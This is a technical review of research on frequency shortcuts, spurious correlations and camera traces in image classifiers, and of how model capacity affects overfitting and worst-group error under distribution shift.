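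On ImageNet, the new method uses six rounds, with patches shrinking from 56 to 2 frequencies on a side, which leaves $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the spectrum. It measures how well a network performs with only the selected frequencies. This is closer to the definition of a frequency shortcut than the earlier method's measure, which was how much worse a network performs without a given frequency.

The search is also faster because each filtered batch gives the losses for many classes at once. Searching ImageNet's 1,000 classes took about 220 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours with the earlier method.

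The table compares the two methods on the ten-class collection. It gives the share of each class's images that a network still recognised from roughly 5% of the frequencies.

| Class | ResNet-18, one at a time | ResNet-18, combinations | ResNet-50, one at a time | ResNet-50, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 8% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Ox | 2% | 90% | 0% | 76% |
| Frog | 14% | 78% | 0% | 46% |
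| Zebra | 80% | 70% | 16% | 78% |
| Container ship | 54% | 76% | 70% | 82% |

The 2023 result that ResNet-50 had largely lost the zebra shortcut was therefore wrong, or at least depended on the method. The new search found a slightly worse set of zebra frequencies for ResNet-18, so it isn't better in every case.

Its main weakness is that it uses only the true-positive rate. A search through thousands of filters for the one with the lowest loss on frogs may find one that makes the network classify every picture as a frog. The results on ImageNet-SCT suggest that this happens. ResNet-18 recognised 27% of the complete tabby-cat pictures but 89% of those filtered with the Siamese-cat selection. For tree frogs, its score rose from 40% to 87%. Removing 95% of the frequencies is unlikely to make a cat easier to recognise, so the filter probably makes the network more likely to classify many kinds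 of picture as a cat. False-positive rates would have shown how often it does this.

### Shortcuts across 1,000 classes

Wang and colleagues applied the new search to four networks trained on the full ImageNet collection: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B and CCT, a compact transformer that also uses convolution. They counted a class as having a shortcut if the network's true-positive rate on filtered images exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, ResNet-18 had shortcuts for 22 classes, ResNet-50 for 33, ViT-B for 54 and CCT for 142. At 90%, each network had shortcuts for only one to three classes. They kept the search short to limit computation and acknowledge that it may have missed some strong shortcuts.

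The only class left for ResNet-18 was "window screen", which the network recognised in 66% of the complete pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies mainly on the selected frequencies and has learned little else about the class. But a picture rebuilt from a few frequencies tends to contain repeating patterns, as a window screen does, so the filtering itself may have made the pictures look more like window screens.

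They then compared the networks' accuracy on complete pictures of classes with and without shortcuts. Classes with shortcuts did better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer photographs of ImageNet-V2, corrupted images, and images altered by FGSM attacks of up to 4/255 of the brightness range. The two groups performed about equally on sketches, and classes with shortcuts did worse on the artistic pictures of ImageNet-R. For example, a network that relied on a dugong's texture still recognised a picture of the animal after corruption or an attack, but relying on texture did not help it with other renditions.

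This comparison is between different classes, and a class that a network recognises from 5% of the frequencies may simply be easier than the others. That could explain its advantage on ordinary and corrupted photographs. The reversal on ImageNet-R is harder to explain this way, because an easy class would normally remain easier than the rest. The reversal is therefore the best evidence in the study that these shortcuts affect generalisation. Most of the shortcuts correspond to texture, which corruptions largely preserve but artists often change.

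CCT had the most shortcut classes of the networks compared, but it was more robust than ResNet-50, scoring 57.7% on corrupted images against ResNet-50's 48.9%. The two networks have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. CCT also recognised complete pictures of its strongest shortcut classes better than filtered ones, so it had learned other useful features, and a shortcut does less harm when a network has other features to use.

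The textures of a dugong or a window screen are strong enough to survive small pixel changes, so the FGSM result is consistent with the earlier point that faint cues are easy to attack. FGSM is a weak attack, so the result doesn't show that shortcuts protect against stronger ones.

### When the shortcut is the coarse part

Most of these studies use pictures of objects, where coarse structure usually shows the object's shape. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks where the useful information is mainly in fine detail, such as identifying fabrics, types of ground, or tissue under a microscope. Networks relied heavily on the coarsest frequencies in these tasks, although the finer ones predicted the label better.

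They represented each image with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only real numbers, and grouped its coefficients into diagonals from low to high frequency. To test how much the network relied on each diagonal, they removed one at a time from the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. In a separate test, they removed progressively more low frequencies from both the training and test images, retraining the network each time.

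Removing low frequencies from both sets raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%. For example, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88% on tissue images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, the comparison set of everyday objects, rose by only 0.6%.

On ground photographs, removing the first diagonal gave most of the benefit. A ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over six training settings, rose from 69.0% to 76.0% after this step and peaked at 76.8% with four diagonals removed. The first diagonal has one coefficient per colour channel, proportional to that channel's average value. About nine tenths of the gain therefore came from removing each picture's overall brightness and colour, and adjusting every photograph to the same average might work just as well.

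Şirin and colleagues define a low-frequency shortcut as one where the network relies mostly on low frequencies and removing them improves in-distribution accuracy. Shortcuts usually hurt only under distribution shift, but those that meet this definition also hurt on ordinary test images. For example, when training photographs are limited, average brightness may happen to identify many of them but predict little about new ones from the same source.

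The definition also leaves out some cues that most researchers would call shortcuts. On galaxy and satellite images, removing low frequencies lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3% to 7%. Low frequencies are therefore a typical shortcut under the definition based on distribution shift, because they help on familiar images and fail on altered ones, but Şirin and colleagues say they are not a shortcut in these tasks.

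Fog mainly affects low frequencies, and it lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by as much as 70%. Networks trained and tested without the lowest frequencies were up to 40% more accurate on foggy images. Part of this gain must come from the test images, because filtering them after adding the fog removed some of it. Şirin and colleagues also tried filtering before and after adding fog, which gave similar trends but also removed some of the fog, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from what the networks had learned.

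Gaussian blur produced the opposite pattern. Ordinary networks lost little accuracy because they relied on coarse features that blur leaves intact. Networks trained on images without low frequencies did better on the recognition tasks but depended more on fine detail, so removing more low frequencies sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their accuracy on blurred images.

Şirin and colleagues ran a test without artificial corruption on NICO++, a collection of everyday objects photographed in different settings, such as on grass or near water. They trained on some settings and tested on others. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 8%, so low-frequency shortcuts aren't limited to tissue and fabric. A broad patch of green or blue behind an object is probably a common one.

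### Resolution, model size and pretraining

Lower image resolution made networks rely more on the coarsest component. On ground photographs, removing it reduced accuracy by 28% at 224 pixels, 41% at 112 pixels and 47% at 56 pixels. On tissue images, the losses were 24%, 33% and 35%. Shrinking an image discards fine detail, so the network has less to use besides coarse cues.

The number of parameters made less difference. Şirin and colleagues trained MobileNet-V3, with 2.5 million parameters, ResNet-50, with 25.6 million, and two vision transformers of intermediate size. All four relied mostly on low frequencies in the tissue, fabric and ground tasks. Removing those frequencies improved accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of network and task. The exceptions were the two transformers on fabrics, which still relied on low frequencies after several diagonals were removed.

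They also tested foundation models, which are large networks that other groups had trained on very big datasets. They kept each model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The first three rows of the table are for ground photographs, and the last two are for tissue images.

| Model | Parameters | Effect of removing low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 million | Accuracy rises by up to 1.5%, and by up to 4% on corrupted images |
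| DINOv3 | 840 million | Accuracy stays level at first, then falls |
| CLIP | 151 million | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Hibou-L | 300 million | Accuracy stays level at first, then falls |
| CONCH | 307 million | Accuracy falls sharply |

Şirin and colleagues credit DINOv3's size with mitigating the shortcut. But DINOv3 was also trained differently from DINOv2, and CLIP, though larger than DINOv2, relied on low frequencies much more. The models whose performance dropped most, CLIP and CONCH, both learned from images paired with text. Şirin and colleagues suggest that broad captions encourage a model to use broad features. That is plausible, but the models had not been trained on filtered images, so the drops may be partly due to unfamiliar input.

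Specialist pretraining didn't guarantee better accuracy either. CONCH, a model made for tissue images, scored 82%, lower than the ResNet-50 that Şirin and colleagues trained from scratch. Without low frequencies, that ResNet-50 came within two points of Hibou-L's 90%, with less than a tenth of the parameters.

### Traces of the camera

Cameras and image-processing software leave barely visible cues in images, including traces of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, and of the camera's make, aperture and exposure. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigate why these cues are retained by vision encoders, the networks that turn images into vectors for other programs to use. The encoder has to infer the settings from the pixels because it never reads them from the file.

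One proposed explanation is that camera settings correlate with what the pictures show. In a large web collection, for instance, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network can then reduce its training error by detecting the settings.

The correlation between JPEG settings and class labels, measured by Cramér's V (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one), was 0.047 in the usual 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Four kinds of encoder were more sensitive to processing and camera settings when trained on the larger version. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the stronger correlation caused the greater sensitivity.

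Stojnić and colleagues provide much stronger evidence with a controlled experiment. They defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. At $p=1$, knowing an image's setting narrows its possible classes from 1,000 to about 45.

As $p$ increased, a ResNet-50's features revealed more about an image's JPEG setting, and also about its resizing, camera make and aperture, although only JPEG compression had been linked to the classes. The network seems to have become more sensitive to low-level traces in general. At high values of $p$, its accuracy fell on the original test images but rose when those images were compressed by the same rule as the training set.

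A repeat of the experiment used real camera settings and three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images. The correlations between camera settings and topics in these sets were 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Of the ResNet-50s trained on them with the CLIP method, the one trained on the most strongly correlated set was the easiest to mislead with camera differences and the worst at recognising ImageNet classes. The results for predicting the camera settings were less clear.

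To measure how easily these traces mislead an encoder, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image using the labelled images whose vectors were most similar to its own. In one condition, the labelled images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all the others had a different one. The other condition reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression misleads it. A similar test used photographs from different types of camera.

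They tried two ways to reduce the problem. The first added colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur to the training images. The second left the encoder unchanged and trained a linear layer on its output to hide the JPEG setting while preserving the rest of the information. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Guessing would identify the JPEG setting 17% of the time.

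| Measure | Ordinary training | Altered training images | Added linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 points | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 points | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

In ordinary ImageNet training, the distraction amounts to only a few percentage points, even in a test designed to produce it. Removing most of it lowers accuracy by one to two points.

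With altered training images, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. I doubt these gains came mainly from the network ignoring camera traces. Training on greyscale and recoloured pictures should help with sketches anyway, since it teaches a network not to depend on colour. The linear layer is a cleaner test because it targets only the JPEG setting. It improved many models on altered and artistic images, especially the models most sensitive to the traces, though it sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

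Only some of these traces are fine detail. Adding blur alone noticeably reduced sensitivity to processing settings but had little effect on sensitivity to camera settings. JPEG compression and resizing mainly affect fine detail, which blur removes. Exposure can change the brightness of the whole picture, and a wide aperture can leave the background out of focus, so a network could detect either from coarse features.

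Camera traces are also useful for some tasks. The networks trained with strong correlations between JPEG settings and classes were better at distinguishing generated images from photographs. For that task, faint traces of how an image was made may be core features.

### When a cue fails

A cue stops working when new images no longer contain it or when it appears with different labels. A painting of a dugong lacks the animal's texture, for example, while a person in zebra print has clear stripes but is not a zebra. A cue's frequency affects which image changes remove it. Blur can remove fine cues, and fog can obscure coarse ones such as the overall brightness of the ground. But either kind can mislead if each class is photographed with a different camera.

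When a texture cue is missing, the drop in accuracy depends on what else the network has learned. Suppose network X classifies 95% of images correctly when the cue is present and 20% when it is missing, while network Y scores 93% and 70%. If 95% of the ordinary test images contain the cue, X scores 91.3% and Y 91.9%. On a set of paintings where only 10% contain the cue, X scores 27.5% and Y 72.3%. A test set of slightly blurred photographs would probably not reveal this gap either, because most of the texture would survive.

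A misleading cue can reduce accuracy more than a missing one. Without the texture, X can still use whatever else it has learned and get 20% right. If the texture appears with another class in the new images, X may rely on it and get almost all of them wrong.

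## How extra capacity changes overfitting under distribution shift

Model size had no consistent effect on frequency shortcuts in those experiments, but capacity can still matter in two ways. A network with enough parameters can memorise the training images on which a shortcut fails, and so reach zero training error while still relying on the shortcut. It can also fit random errors in the training labels, which may reduce accuracy only slightly on images similar to the training images but much more on altered ones.

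### Memorising the exceptions

Suppose a spurious cue gives the wrong label for 100 of 1,000 training images, and a noisy core cue gives the wrong label for 200, with the same 20% error rate whether or not the spurious cue is right. A classifier that has to fit every training image can follow one cue and memorise the images that cue gets wrong. That means memorising 100 images with the spurious cue or 200 with the core cue, so a classifier that tends to memorise less will follow the spurious cue.

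Memorising training images doesn't help a network classify new ones. On new images from the same source, the spurious cue is wrong 10% of the time and the core cue 20%, so the spurious cue does better on an ordinary test. But it gets every exception wrong, so its worst-group error is 100%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for ordinary training, where relying on a spurious feature can improve in-distribution performance.

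A classifier that is too small to memorise anything will also prefer the spurious cue under ordinary training, because relying on that cue misclassifies fewer images. Reweighting changes this by giving the 100 exceptions as much total influence as the other 900 images. The spurious cue's weighted error is then 50%, since relying on it misclassifies all of the exceptions and none of the other images, while the core cue's error is still 20%. If this account is right, model size should matter a lot with reweighting and much less without it.

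*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on two image datasets. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the background usually matches the type of bird. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA consists of portraits, which the models had to classify as blond or not blond. Hair colour correlates with gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men.

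For CelebA, they trained 10-layer ResNets of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and trained only a linear classifier on those features. The table shows the results with reweighting.

| | Small model, worst-group training error | Small model, worst-group test error | Models that fit every training image, worst-group test error |
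|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had lower average error, so they would have looked better on an ordinary test. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, as expected from the example. These experiments vary capacity but not image frequency. A water background is probably a coarse cue, and gender affects many parts of a portrait.

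Sagawa and colleagues found in simulations with 3,000 artificial examples that the harm from extra capacity depends on the data. When 10% of the examples were exceptions to the spurious correlation and the core features were much noisier than the spurious ones, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models had about 55%. When they replaced the spurious features with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

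### Why reweighting stops working

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each exception. Once a network fits every training image confidently, that loss is close to zero, so multiplying it has little effect. If a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss can fit every example, it converges in direction to the smallest weights that do so with a margin of at least 1, as the fully connected networks of Gunasekar and colleagues do. The group weights don't affect this solution, so reweighted and ordinary training end at the same classifier.

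Training that favours small weights also favours memorising fewer examples. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, each input contains one core number, one spurious number and many noise numbers. With enough noise numbers, the noise vectors of any two training examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes the output for that example and hardly affects any other. If the noise vector has squared length $s$, changing the output by 2 requires $\alpha=2/s$, which adds $4/s$ to the sum of squared weights. Memorising 200 examples adds $800/s$, twice the $400/s$ added by memorising 100.

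Sagawa and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small reweighted model can stay below a quarter. The result for large models assumes that at most one training example in 2,001 is an exception and that there are at least 100 exceptions, so it applies only to training sets of more than 200,000 examples. In the simulations, extra capacity does harm even when exceptions make up a far larger share of the examples, so the theorem's conditions are probably much stricter than necessary.

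Reweighted and ordinary training are also equivalent only in the limit of long training without a penalty on large weights. In the experiments, a stronger penalty lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error.

### Training on fewer images

Removing training images works better than reweighting them. In the example, suppose we keep all 100 exceptions and a random 100 of the other 900 images. The spurious cue now fails on 100 of the 200 images and the core cue fails on about 40, so a classifier that must fit all 200 has fewer images to memorise if it follows the core cue.

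Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of the training images in CelebA and 4.6% in Waterbirds. A large CelebA model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small model trained on all the images with reweighting had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%, respectively. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors than smaller ones.

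The method needs a group label for every training image, so someone has to know about the spurious cue beforehand. That is easy for a water background but harder for an invisible camera trace, unless the image files record the camera.

### Larger models without reweighting

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training, which people use when they don't know the groups. They varied the depth and width of several CNN families and the language model BERT, and trained each network until it fitted all or nearly all of its training data.

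Larger networks did no worse on the worst group in any of these comparisons. Size made almost no difference for networks trained from scratch. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds, where moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error by about 18%, but size hardly mattered on two CelebA tasks.

This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size neither fixed nor severely worsened models trained without reweighting. The memorisation account can also explain the improvement with pretraining if larger pretrained networks have core features that fail on fewer images. Suppose pretraining reduces the core cue's failures in the example from 200 images to 50. A classifier that must fit every image then has fewer to memorise if it uses the core cue, even though the exceptions are as rare as before. Pham and colleagues didn't test this explanation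 and left the role of pretraining to future work.

The finding that larger models don't hurt is also relative to a low baseline. In one of the study's comparisons, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds, while the published figure for group DRO, which uses group labels to reduce the worst group's loss directly, was 84.6%. Group DRO works well mainly when combined with strong regularisation, which limits memorisation.

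### When every perfect fit fails

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no training method can fit every training image and still avoid the shortcut.

Their training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. An input with label $y=\pm1$ is $y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s$ plus random noise, where $\mu_c$ is the core pattern and $\mu_s$ the spurious one. The number $\theta$ measures how strongly the spurious pattern goes with the label. It is 1 in the first environment and lower in the second, and it could be anything between −1 and 1 in use. A linear classifier with weights $w$ has error

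$$Q\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$ (and the latter is positive), the fraction is zero or negative at $\theta=-1$, so the classifier does no better than guessing there.

Wald and colleagues show that this happens with high probability to any method that separates the training data by a given margin, however small, if the inputs have enough dimensions and the spurious pattern is strong enough relative to the core one. Setting $w=\mu_c$ fits the training data perfectly and ignores the spurious pattern, but the training data don't contain enough information to distinguish this solution from the other perfect fits.

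The paper also gives a method that works in the same setting because it doesn't have to fit every example. It trains one classifier per environment on half the data, then uses the other half to choose each classifier's weight in a combination. The weights must give positive examples the same average combined score in both environments. For example, if $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and −½ in the second, the two classifiers are roughly $\mu_c+\mu_s$ and $\mu_c-\tfrac12\mu_s$. Adding half of the first to all of the second gives $1.5\mu_c$, so the spurious pattern $\mu_s$ cancels. The second stage has only two weights to set, so it can't memorise its data.

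One experiment on Waterbirds used random features of a pretrained ResNet-18, much as Sagawa and colleagues had done, and added a penalty for the gap between the two backgrounds in how often the model missed positive examples. The penalty reduced this gap in small models but stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the models began to fit every training image. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by an average of 20% regardless of model size.

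The proof covers only linear classifiers, though Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to others. It also doesn't cover invariances that designers build in through the architecture or by altering the training images. For example, if designers blur the images before training, no classifier of any size can learn a high-frequency trace that the blur removed.

### Fitting noise in faint directions

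Capacity can also matter when no cue changes its meaning. Suppose the label is a number that equals $w^*\cdot x$ plus random noise, and this relation stays the same in use. If the components of $x$ are uncorrelated with mean zero, and component $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, learned weights $w$ produce an extra squared error of

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(w_i-w_i^*)^2$$

A model that fits the noise in its training labels has errors in its weights. If the weights are off by 0.1 in each of 1,000 directions, and the images have variance 0.001 in each direction, this adds $1{,}000\times0.001\times0.01=0.01$ to the mean squared error. If a distribution shift raises the variance in those directions to 0.1, the same weight errors add 1. An ordinary test would barely detect them, because the training and test images both vary little in those directions.

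In photographs, the low-variance directions are largely the high spatial frequencies. If image statistics are the same at every position, the uncorrelated directions are the waves of the Fourier transform, and $\lambda_i$ is the power of wave $i$. Pixel noise that adds 0.099 to every variance increases a variance of 0.001 a hundredfold, to 0.1, but increases a variance of 1 by only about 10%, to 1.099.

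The image spectrum suggests that a classifier's noisiest weights are often on fine detail, and that their effects show up on grainy photographs. This is an inference, because the theorems in this area concern directions of high and low variance in general, not image frequency specifically.

### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits its training labels exactly, including their noise, but its excess error on new data still shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. It can happen in linear regression when a few major directions in the input data carry most of the variance and the label information, and very many minor directions have small, similar variances. The exact fit with the smallest weights then spreads the label noise so thinly over the minor directions that the noise hardly affects new predictions.

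Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, analyse what happens when the variances change after training. With $n$ training examples and $k$ major directions, the part of the error that comes from fitting noise is roughly

$$\alpha\,\frac{k}{n}+\beta\,\frac{n}{R},\qquad R=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

in units of the label noise and up to constant factors. $R$ is the effective number of minor directions, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. The shift multiplies the variance of the major directions by $\alpha$ and that of the minor ones by $\beta$, and $\alpha=\beta=1$ means no shift. The table uses $n=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and minor directions of equal variance.

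| Minor directions | No shift | Minor variances 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 10.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 10 million | 0.0101 | 0.02 |

With 100,000 minor directions, overfitting appears harmless before the shift, but the shift makes the error about 50 times larger. With 10 million, the shift only doubles it. Extra dimensions therefore protect against this kind of shift, but not against an increase in the variance of the major directions.

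Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, allow the variances and correlations to change in any way. They prove that overfitting remains benign if the change in the major directions is limited and the overall variance in the minor directions stays similar or falls, regardless of how that variance is distributed among them.

If the minor directions gain a lot of variance, overfitting may stop being benign. Tang and colleagues give an example in which the error of ridge regression, which penalises large weights, can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, however strong the penalty, so four times as much data halves the error at best. With principal component regression, the error in the same example shrinks at a rate of $1/n$, so four times as much data reduces it to about a quarter. This method uses half the data to find the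 major directions and the other half to fit a model that uses only those directions.

For photographs, ignoring the minor directions would be much like low-pass filtering. The guarantee requires the label to depend mainly on the major directions, so it would suit classifying objects by coarse shape better than telling fabrics apart.

### Do photographs meet the conditions?

We can estimate $R$ for photographs from the inverse-square law. A 224-pixel greyscale image has about 39,000 waves out to $r=112$. If we count the roughly 300 waves with $r<10$ as the $k$ major directions, the effective number of the rest, $R$, is only about 7,400 because their variances are so unequal. Benign overfitting would need the number of training images, $n$, to be much larger than 300 and much smaller than 7,400. With 1,500 images, $k/n$ and $n/R$ are both about 0.2, so neither is negligible. ImageNet is far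 outside this range, with more than a million images. Linear theory is therefore a poor guide to how much noise a large classifier of photographs can fit safely.

Mallinar and colleagues came closest to testing this on real images. They reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, trained linear models that fitted every training image, and tested them on blurred and noisy copies of the test images. Blur reduced the variance and made the models more accurate than they were on clean images. Noise added variance in the directions where the images varied least and made the models less accurate. Both results are consistent with the models having harmful weights on fine detail. But they measured variance along directions derived from the data and did not divide the images into frequency bands, so the frequency interpretation is still an inference.

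Experiments by Mallinar and colleagues also show why the number of parameters can be misleading. In linear regression, each input dimension has one parameter, so the two increase together. In a neural network, adding hidden units adds parameters without changing the input. Mallinar and colleagues trained three-layer networks of different widths on artificial data and found that width had little effect on whether the networks behaved like the linear theory. They did so only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples.

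CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so it belongs to the second case. ResNets trained on it until they fitted every image did worse on blurred and noisy images than on clean ones, although blur was less harmful than noise, as the theory would suggest.

### When more parameters reduce the error

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer and a trained output layer. Adding hidden units to this network increases the number of parameters without changing the input dimension. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are a linear function of them plus noise. After training, the variances of the inputs change but the labelling function doesn't.

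They prove that, once the model has more parameters than training examples, adding more never increases the error on the shifted data. They qualify this for shifts that change the overall scale of the inputs, where the systematic part of the error (the bias) can rise as the model grows.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also find that, as the number of excess parameters varies, error after the shift changes linearly with error before it, at least without regularisation. Researchers had already seen this pattern in real classifiers, where a gain of 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10 goes with an average gain of 1.7 points on a newer test set of the same kind. The Waterbirds results show that the pattern doesn't hold for shifts in group proportions, so better in-distribution accuracy doesn't always mean better accuracy after a shift.

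*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar network with ReLUs under a different shift, which adds a random change $\delta$ to each input. The change is independent of the input and can be about as large as the input. Under the paper's conditions, overfitting is benign on in-distribution data, but a constant amount of extra error remains on shifted data however many examples the model trains on. Adding hidden units reduces this error.

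This again happens because the model spreads label noise over many directions. More hidden units make the noisy parts of different examples closer to perpendicular, so a random change to an input is less likely to line up with any of them. Averaging the outputs of several networks with different random first layers has a similar effect. If part of each network's error is independent of the others', averaging four networks cuts the variance of that part to a quarter.

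Independence is the most important assumption here. Sensor grain unrelated to the image roughly satisfies it. Adversarial perturbations violate it because the attacker chooses them to suit the image and the network. Hao and colleagues cite earlier theory in which extra parameters make benignly overfitted models more vulnerable to these attacks.

### Scale and shape

Very large vision models appear to rely less on texture. When ViT-22B, a vision transformer with about 22 billion parameters, classified the hybrid pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, 87% of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape. The figure is 96% for people and 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. No other model had reached 87% at the time.

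ViT-22B's result doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the model also trained on a far larger image collection than ImageNet. A high score doesn't require a large model either, since training on repainted pictures brought a ResNet-50 to 81%. In newer measurements by Burgert and colleagues, better training changed which cues a ResNet-50 relied on without changing its size.

A high shape score also does not show that a model uses lower image frequencies, as results from the network trained on repainted pictures showed. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train small and large networks on the same images in the same way, then remove one frequency band at a time.

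### Why the results differ

The table compares the assumptions of the studies that vary capacity.

| Study | What changes after training | Training | What grows | Effect of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | How often the cue fails | Reweighted | Network width or random features | Worst-group error rises |
| Pham and colleagues | How often the cue fails | Ordinary | Depth or width | Worst-group error falls or stays level |
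| Wald and colleagues | The cue's relation to the label | Penalties against using the cue | Input dimensions or random features | The penalties stop working |
| Mallinar and colleagues | Variance of the inputs | Smallest weights that fit | Input dimensions | Error from fitting noise falls |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | Variance of the inputs | Ordinary or ridge regression | Random features | Error falls or stays level |
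| Hao and colleagues | A random change to each input | Smallest weights that fit | Random features | Error falls |

Reweighting explains the apparent conflict between the results of Sagawa and colleagues and those of Pham and colleagues. It forces a small model to use the core cue but not a large one, so increasing model size removes this benefit. Ordinary training doesn't provide the benefit, so increasing model size can't remove it.

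The kind of shift explains most of the remaining disagreement. Hao and colleagues contrast their result with the work of Sagawa and Wald, but the two sides make different assumptions about the labels. When only the inputs change, the best predictor for the training data remains the best, and a larger model may estimate it more accurately. But if a cue's relation to the label changes, a model that estimates the training relation more accurately still includes the spurious cue. A larger network could therefore handle random grain better and still depend on a camera trace that identifies one class.

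Whether more data helps depends on where it comes from. If we enlarge the 1,000-image collection tenfold from the same sources, the spurious cue fails on about 1,000 images and the core cue on about 2,000, so the spurious cue still requires less memorisation. If we instead add 1,000 images from a new source, where the spurious cue fails on 400 and the core cue on 200, then in total the spurious cue fails on 500 of the 2,000 images and the core cue on 400. The core cue now requires less memorisation, so even a network large enough to memorise everything would do better to use it.

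## Training changes that move reliance across the spectrum

Adding images from a new source works only if researchers can find images on which the cue fails. Otherwise, they can alter the images they already have or change how the network learns from them. These changes also serve as causal tests, because if reliance on a band of frequencies causes a failure, reducing that reliance should remove the failure. A full test measures both the reliance and the failure before and after the change, but few studies do this.

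### Adding one wave at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured both in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They added a single wave of fixed strength to each test image and recorded the network's error rate. They repeated this for every wave and plotted the error rates on what they call a Fourier heat map, a grid with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

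Yin and colleagues found that a CNN with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They trained a second network on images with Gaussian pixel noise and a third on adversarial images. Both were much less sensitive to high frequencies than the first, but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. The table gives the accuracy of these networks on corrupted images, along with that of a fourth trained with AutoAugment. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies.

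| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast change | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

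Noise training lowered accuracy by 3 points on clean images and 18 on foggy ones, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the fog result. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9 points on clean images and 17 on foggy ones, so about half of its drop on fog may be unrelated to frequency.

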